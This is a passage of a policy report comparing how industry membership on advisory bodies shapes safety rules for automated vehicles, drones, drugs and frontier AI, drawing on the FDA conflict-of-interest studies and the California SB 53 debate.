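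CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* (2026) credited the suppliers' own experts with helping to "engineer" the framework. The suppliers still objected to some of the data that vehicles must store, because of the cost. OICA opposed a separate test drive for the lights of automated vehicles, calling it "unnecessary and duplicative" because the new regulation would cover the subject.

A government-led forum can therefore adopt much of an industry plan. The plan may have been the best available, since NHTSA had warned that fixed tests were easy to cheat on. But the companies wanted officials to examine the evidence before sale, whereas the US drone committees wanted to avoid that for most drones.

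US carmakers took a different position on the same text. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported its adoption at the UN but opposed applying several parts of it at home. It called the pre-sale review of the safety case "fundamentally a type-approval mechanism" and said NHTSA had neither the legal power nor the technical staff to run it. It wanted manufacturers to be allowed to use independent reviewers from their own organisations, and suggested that officials could audit a company's tests instead of running their own.

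Many of these manufacturers also sell cars in Europe, where they need approval before sale. Their objections seem to depend heavily on the system they already have. Some of their legal points are fair, because US law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and "competent and careful" is hard to measure. The alliance was less consistent about how detailed the text should be, complaining that the text was too vague about how much testing was enough and too prescriptive about how to show that a simulation was credible.

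The US government also supported more at the UN than it required at home. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explained that a country that accepts a global regulation is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must give reasons if it decides not to. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley, predicted that the United States would "almost certainly" not write the text into its own rules. In July 2026 NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

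Outside parties could propose changes at the UN, with mixed results. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an animal welfare group, asked the forum to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the forum postponed the question until after the vote. The European Transport Safety Council has since joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in a series of proposals on how a car should hand control back to a person. The privacy groups on the drone committee had votes but few allies, which left them in a much weaker position than an outside group with governments as co-sponsors.

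But governments do not always want more testing. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a plan to regulate AI in vehicles through companies' management systems. One advantage it listed was avoiding both separate test procedures for AI in each product and new approvals when a model is updated.

### Germany's ethics commission

Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court, chaired the 14-member commission. Two members (14%) worked for carmakers, Daimler and Volkswagen. The others included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of a motorists' club and the head of the national consumer federation. Counting Henning Kagermann, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, as an industry member would raise industry's share to 21%.

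The commission published 20 rules in June 2017. It considered automated driving justifiable only if it caused less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". It made the state responsible for safety and wanted officials to license and monitor the systems. It also wanted an independent expert body to review the principles for programming the cars, and a neutral organisation to catalogue difficult traffic situations, which could be used to develop acceptance tests.

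The commission set out ethical principles, so it did not specify how many miles a car should drive or how a laboratory should test it. Its call for official licensing was also not very new, since German cars already needed approval.

The German parliament had passed its first law on automated driving before the commission reported. A second law, in 2021, allowed cars without a driver in approved areas. The manufacturer needs a permit from the federal motor vehicle authority and must show it that the car meets the technical requirements. A state authority must also approve the area, and a person must be able to supervise the car remotely and switch it off. The law does not create the independent review body that the commission had suggested.

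One of the commission's firmest rules prohibited programming a car to choose between victims of an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age or sex, and the 2021 law contains a similar ban. The EU's AI expert group, in which industry had 46% of the seats, did not name any use of AI as always unacceptable. This difference may reflect industry's share of the seats, but the German rule was easy for carmakers to accept because they had no commercial reason to want such software.

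### Britain's second approval

Two public bodies that work on law reform, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, reviewed the rules for self-driving vehicles at the British government's request. Judges and other lawyers lead them, and no commissioner represents a company. Between 2018 and 2021 they held three public consultations, in which companies, insurers, safety groups and disability organisations could comment.

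Their final report, in January 2022, contained 75 recommendations. A vehicle would first need ordinary approval, under British or international rules. The government would then decide separately whether it was safe enough to drive itself. A company would have to submit a safety case and take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. After that, a regulator would compare the vehicles' safety record with that of human drivers, and could fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

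The commissions thought the acceptable level of risk was a political question, so they left it to ministers. But they proposed making it a crime for a company to hide safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and senior managers could also be criminally liable. This addresses a weakness of any system based on a safety case, since officials depend on the company for most of the evidence.

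The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows most of this plan, including the second approval, the criminal offences, continuing safety checks and independent inspectors to investigate incidents. It also requires ministers to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Ministers must consult organisations that represent road users and road safety as well as businesses, a more specific requirement than the balance requirement in US law.

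This is the clearest example of an independent body asking for more proof of safety than the existing system required. But the Act leaves most testing details to later rules, and it does not require every vehicle to be tested by a laboratory independent of both the company and the government. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how closely officials will examine safety cases.

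### California's academics and SB 53

California's working group on frontier models, the most advanced AI models, began after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom instead asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

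No company had a seat, though two of the three leaders had industry ties. Li had co-founded the AI company World Labs, and Chayes had worked at Microsoft for more than 20 years. As with the EU's academics, these ties do not prove bias.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It argued that developers' own tests were not enough, because outside assessors are independent and have a wider range of expertise. It recommended a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for researchers who test models in good faith, since a company's terms of use may otherwise let it block or sue them. It also supported protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. But it did not call for compulsory outside testing before release, and it took no position on any particular bill.

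Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Encourage it and be open about it | Developers publish their approach to it and the extent to which they used it |
| Legal protection for outside testers | Recommended | Not included |
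| Safety information | More public disclosure | Published safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Incidents | Reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection for employees who work on safety |

Under SB 53, a developer can forgo outside testing of its model if it discloses that no outsider tested it. It must still assess catastrophic risks and follow its own published framework, and it can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. On the scale used for the other cases, this is closest to self-certification, except that the developer also writes most of the standard it must meet.

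An earlier version of the bill went further than the academics had recommended and would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. The working group had praised outside assessment without saying that it should be compulsory, so it may have given legislators little help in defending the audits.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI, whose independent drafters also included no company representatives, requires outside tests unless an exemption applies. The EU's drafters were explaining how to meet a law that already required developers to evaluate their models, while the California group was advising a governor who had just vetoed compulsory audits. The two groups had similar membership, so their requests probably differed more because of their tasks and the politics than because of who their members were.

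### Comparing like with like

| Group | Industry's part | Proof of safety before the group's work | What the group supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN vehicle forum | No votes; strong role in drafting | Approval of ordinary cars in most member countries, self-certification in the US | Official review of a safety case |
| German ethics commission | 2 of 14 members | Government approval of ordinary cars | Official licensing and monitoring |
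| Law Commissions | Consultation only | Government approval of ordinary cars | A second approval for self-driving |
| California working group | No company seats | Nothing binding for AI models | Disclosure and voluntary outside assessment |
| FAA drone committee, 2021 | 60% of members | Waivers, exemptions or type certification | Declarations or pilots' inspections for most drones |

Legal tradition predicts what these groups recommended about as well as membership does. The three groups that worked on cars supported government approval, and they came mostly from places that already had it. The US had no such approval, and its second committee on transport innovation, in which industry held at most a third of the seats, asked for better crash data.

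It is fairer to compare the groups by whether they wanted more or less outside checking than the law already required. The Law Commissions wanted more, the German commission kept the existing requirements, and the two drone committees, which had industry majorities, wanted less. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because a small drone is less dangerous than a car and the FAA had asked the 2021 committee to make long-distance flights routine.

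The closest match for the drone committees is JARUS, an international group of national aviation authorities. In 2019 it published a method for assessing the risk of drone flights, which the EU then adopted. The method has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the operator only declares that it meets a safety requirement. At the middle level it must supply evidence, and at the highest a competent third party must confirm that the evidence is good enough. Regulators, who don't sell drones, therefore also accepted declarations for low-risk flights. This supports the drone committee's claim that full certification was excessive for such flights.

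The groups differed more on riskier flights, for which the 2021 committee would still have let manufacturers prove their own designs and made outside audits optional. Groups with and without an industry majority can agree that a simple product needs only a simple check. But even after allowing for differences in law and technology, the industry-majority drone committees were somewhat more willing to let companies vouch for their own products when a failure could kill someone. With so few groups to compare, a different choice of cases could weaken that pattern.

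## Does research on other advisory committees show that membership matters?

Membership matters, but the measured effects are mostly small. On committees that advise the US drug regulator, members with financial ties only to a drug's maker were more likely than others to vote for the drug. But in one study of 76 votes, excluding members with company ties would not have changed any result. Studies of European expert groups help explain why companies hold so many seats, but not what companies achieve with them. None of this research covers company delegates drafting the first rules for a new technology, so applying it to drones or AI involves some guesswork.

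### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. These committees are easier to study than the drone committees because they meet in public, declare their members' financial ties and have held hundreds of similar votes.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, asked whether FDA advisory committee members with ties to drug companies voted differently. They read the records of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a tie, such as shares or consulting fees. The FDA rarely excluded anyone.

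The researchers could analyse the committee's yes-or-no votes on specific drugs at 76 meetings. They recounted the votes without the people who had ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the majority result never changed. People with any such tie were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug.

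The sample was small. Thirty-four of the votes were unanimous, and only 11 meetings allowed a comparison between members with ties to the drug's own maker and the rest. Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were more likely to support the drug, although the competitor would presumably have preferred a rejection. People who work with any drug company may think better of the industry.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting for a drug were 1.49 times as high for members with ties only to its maker as for members with no ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. There was no clear difference between members with ties to both the maker and its competitors and members with no ties.

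Odds are not the same as chances. Suppose a member without ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, which means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. For a member with ties only to the maker, the odds and the chance of a yes vote would be:

1.5 × 1.49 ≈ 2.24, and 2.24 ÷ 3.24 ≈ 69%

A member of the maker's advisory board would have about an 88% chance of voting for the drug. If three people on a committee of 12 had a 69% chance of voting for it instead of 60%, the drug would gain about 0.3 votes on average. So individual members can have a real bias that almost never changes the result unless the vote is close.

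These comparisons do not show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company may hire doctors who already like its drug. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) offers a better test because it studies a change in membership that came from an act of Congress rather than the FDA's own preferences. The law in effect kept people with conflicts off the committees. The members' average expertise then dropped sharply, and votes for approval became more common.

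Someone worried about industry influence would expect the opposite. Other things may have changed at the same time, including the drugs under review. But if the law caused the change, it supports part of the information argument, since the more expert members seem to have been harder to convince. The study's other results depended on the definition of a conflict. Under the FDA's narrow definition, members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval, and under a broader one they were less likely.

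Seats for patients and consumers do not guarantee independence either. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties affected votes. A group can also take money from donors and still oppose them, as Access Now did on the EU's AI expert group.

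### A recount of the painkiller votes

In February 2005, a 32-member FDA panel voted on whether three painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, should be on sale despite evidence that they could harm the heart. Merck had already withdrawn Vioxx. According to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*, ten of the members had worked for Merck, Pfizer (which made Celebrex and Bextra) or Novartis (which wanted to sell a similar drug).

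| Drug | Whole panel (for–against) | Ten members with company ties | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Across the three drugs, the ten members cast 28 of their 30 votes (93%) in favour, compared with 37 of 66 (56%) for the rest of the panel, as California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* reported. Without them, the panel would have voted against both Bextra and Vioxx.

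The FDA would probably have filled the ten seats with other people, so replacing the votes is fairer than deleting them. Of the other 22 members, 8 (36%) supported Vioxx. If ten replacements had supported it at the same rate, about four would have voted for it, and the drug would have lost, about 12 votes to 20.

Even this recount depends on the assumption that the company ties explain the difference. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, reported that rheumatologists' votes decided the outcome. Rheumatologists treat people with arthritis, so they may have valued the drugs more than heart specialists did. They may also have been more likely to get consulting work from the drugs' makers. Their speciality could explain both the ties and the votes.

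A recount also doesn't account for what members say to each other. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined a panel on heart devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. If speaking order matters, removing ten people would change the discussion as well as the count.

Members with company ties may have changed the panel's advice, but that advice did not keep Bextra on the market. In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug because of the lack of long-term data on heart safety, reports of life-threatening skin reactions and the absence of any proven advantage over similar drugs.

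The FDA usually acts in line with its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that it did so after 262 of 298 votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. This is weak evidence that the committees influenced the agency, because they may instead have correctly guessed what it was going to do. The paper also mentions that the FDA may put together a committee that will favour the decision it already wants.

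### How companies get their seats

Agencies often say they set up committees to get expertise, and some evidence supports this. In a working paper on US committees created or renewed between 2001 and 2011, Doherty (2013) found support for the idea that agency heads use them in technical fields to get expertise more cheaply. The rival explanation was that agency heads use committees to control staff who disagree with them. We can't tell from either explanation whether the advice is any good.

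The campaign group ALTER-EU examined the European Commission's expert groups and found that big business held 52% of the seats that did not go to governments, while trade unions held 3%, according to CIO, a technology magazine. Vikberg (2020), in *Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas*, covered all 223 expert groups that included interest groups and compared organisations of producers with those that represent wider causes, such as consumer protection or the environment. Producers were over-represented in most expert groups, but much less so in some policy areas, including civil rights and social policy.

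Vikberg counted trade unions as producers, so these results do not measure industry's share alone. They suggest that technical need only partly explains the imbalance. Organisations representing wider causes had more seats in expert groups that dealt with farm and regional spending, where the public can easily see who gains, and in groups run by the Commission's newer departments. Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2015), in *Societal Inclusion in Expert Venues*, also found striking differences between departments. Which department runs a group on a new technology may therefore affect who gets a seat.

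An industry majority can arise even when officials do not favour industry. In *Biased access?*, Rasmussen and Gross (2014) compared the members of the Commission's committees with the EU's register of interest groups. Business dominated the committees, but officials did not generally favour it over other kinds of group when choosing members. For example, if 60% of registered groups represent business and officials favour no kind of group, business will get about 60% of the seats.

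This is a useful correction, but comparing expert groups with the register makes them look more representative than they are, because the register lists organisations that already have the money and structure to lobby in Brussels. In most places, pedestrians who might be hit by a delivery drone have no lobby group of their own, so an even-handed choice from the register can still leave them out.

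### Does it help to give every side a seat?

US agencies have tried a more balanced kind of committee. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings together companies, citizen groups, other affected parties and its own staff to agree on a proposed rule. The committee meets in public, and if it reaches consensus, the agency typically proposes the agreed text. Supporters promised that this would save time and prevent lawsuits.

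In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises. The 12 negotiated rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had finished took an average of 1,013 days, compared with 1,108 days for a sample of the agency's more substantial rules. Earlier researchers had found a much larger difference, but they had studied only four negotiated rules. Three more negotiated rules were still unfinished, and even if the EPA had completed them at the end of 1996, the average for negotiated rules would have risen to 1,129 days, longer than the average for the comparison sample.

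Coglianese also reported that opponents challenged 6 of the 12 rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. Twelve rules is a small sample, and the agency could have chosen to negotiate its hardest rules, although Coglianese looked for signs of this and found none.

Neither measure shows whether the rules were good. Freeman and Langbein drew on a study of the EPA's negotiations and concluded that negotiation was better than ordinary rulemaking at producing information and building trust, and that participants found the resulting rules more acceptable. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that studies had reached different conclusions and that researchers disagreed on how to measure success. A regulator may therefore learn more when every side is represented, but disputes may still continue.

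### Influence without a seat

Companies can also influence a rule without joining a committee. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. Business sent more than 57% of the comments in this sample and public interest groups sent 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

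Earlier studies had found little sign of this bias. A link between comments and changes does not prove that the comments caused the changes, because a company may ask for something the agency already planned to do.

Groups can also lobby the White House while it reviews draft rules, the stage that the FAA's long-distance drone rule has reached. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Lobbying may not have caused all of these changes, since companies may concentrate on rules that the White House already dislikes.

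An agency's explanation of a rule is an unreliable guide to who influenced it. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text (cited in Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Love argues that agencies mention comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. If the FAA discusses a committee's advice in a rule's preamble, officials considered that advice, but they may have reached the same conclusion without it.

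### What do companies tell AI regulators?

Tran and colleagues studied AI policy using 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. They extracted the sources each comment cited and compared comments of equal length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did.

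This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. It also counts somewhat against the information argument, since most of the documented research came from elsewhere. But a company can describe its own test results without citing anything, or share them in a private meeting. The researchers also could not measure whether the citations made any difference, because many of the proposals had not led to a rule.

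Most other recent work on industry influence over AI rules consists of arguments or interviews, with little data on outcomes.

Tran and colleagues cite earlier research, including a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, that describes AI rules as vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms increase that danger.

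*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that technology companies are only one of the interests that could sway an AI regulator. Lawyers, teachers, media companies and health care providers could all lose business to AI, and might want rules that protect them. This is a good reason not to assume that every critic of the industry is disinterested, but it does not reduce the companies' influence.

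### Why cause is hard to show

A convincing experiment would need two committees with the same task, one with an industry majority and one without, and members assigned to them at random. Agencies do not appoint committees this way, so researchers cannot compare the rule that followed a committee's advice with the rule that a different committee would have led to.

The largest problem is that officials who already want a light rule may fill a committee with companies. The drug votes are some evidence that such choices do not explain everything. The FDA chose all the members, yet those with ties only to a drug's maker voted differently from those with no ties. Cooper and Riskind's result supports the same conclusion, because Congress forced the change in membership. But both studies measured votes, which an agency can ignore.

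Similar wording does not prove regulatory capture either. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match what one group wants even if that group has not captured the regulator.

Researchers can also underestimate a committee's influence. If a company fails to get its way on a committee and then succeeds at the White House, researchers who study only the committee's recommendations will record a failure. And if members don't raise an idea because they know the majority would reject it, researchers will have no vote to count.

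### From drug votes to drones and AI

FDA advisers usually answer a narrow question about one product, with clinical trial results available and an agency that does its own reviews. The 2021 drone committee had to recommend what evidence companies should have to provide, at a time when the FAA had no established safety targets for drones. Members probably have more influence in that situation, because the regulator has less to compare their advice with. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared old technologies with new ones.

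The members also differed. The drug studies mostly concern doctors and scientists with outside income from companies, and the industry's own representative on an FDA committee had no vote, while companies' delegates on the drone committee could vote. The 2014 study found a much stronger effect for people on a company's advisory board than for people with ties to that company in general, so it is reasonable to expect an even stronger effect for employees. But everyone knows whom an employee speaks for, which makes the advice easier to discount.

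Excluding people with company ties could also do more harm in a new field, where there may be few other experts, though how much more would depend on the question. The 2016 committee on flights over people learned about injuries mostly from outside the industry, so it could probably have managed without the drone companies on that subject. For an unreleased AI model, the developer may be the only one that has the relevant test results, and a regulator that kept the developer's staff off a committee would need another way to get those results.
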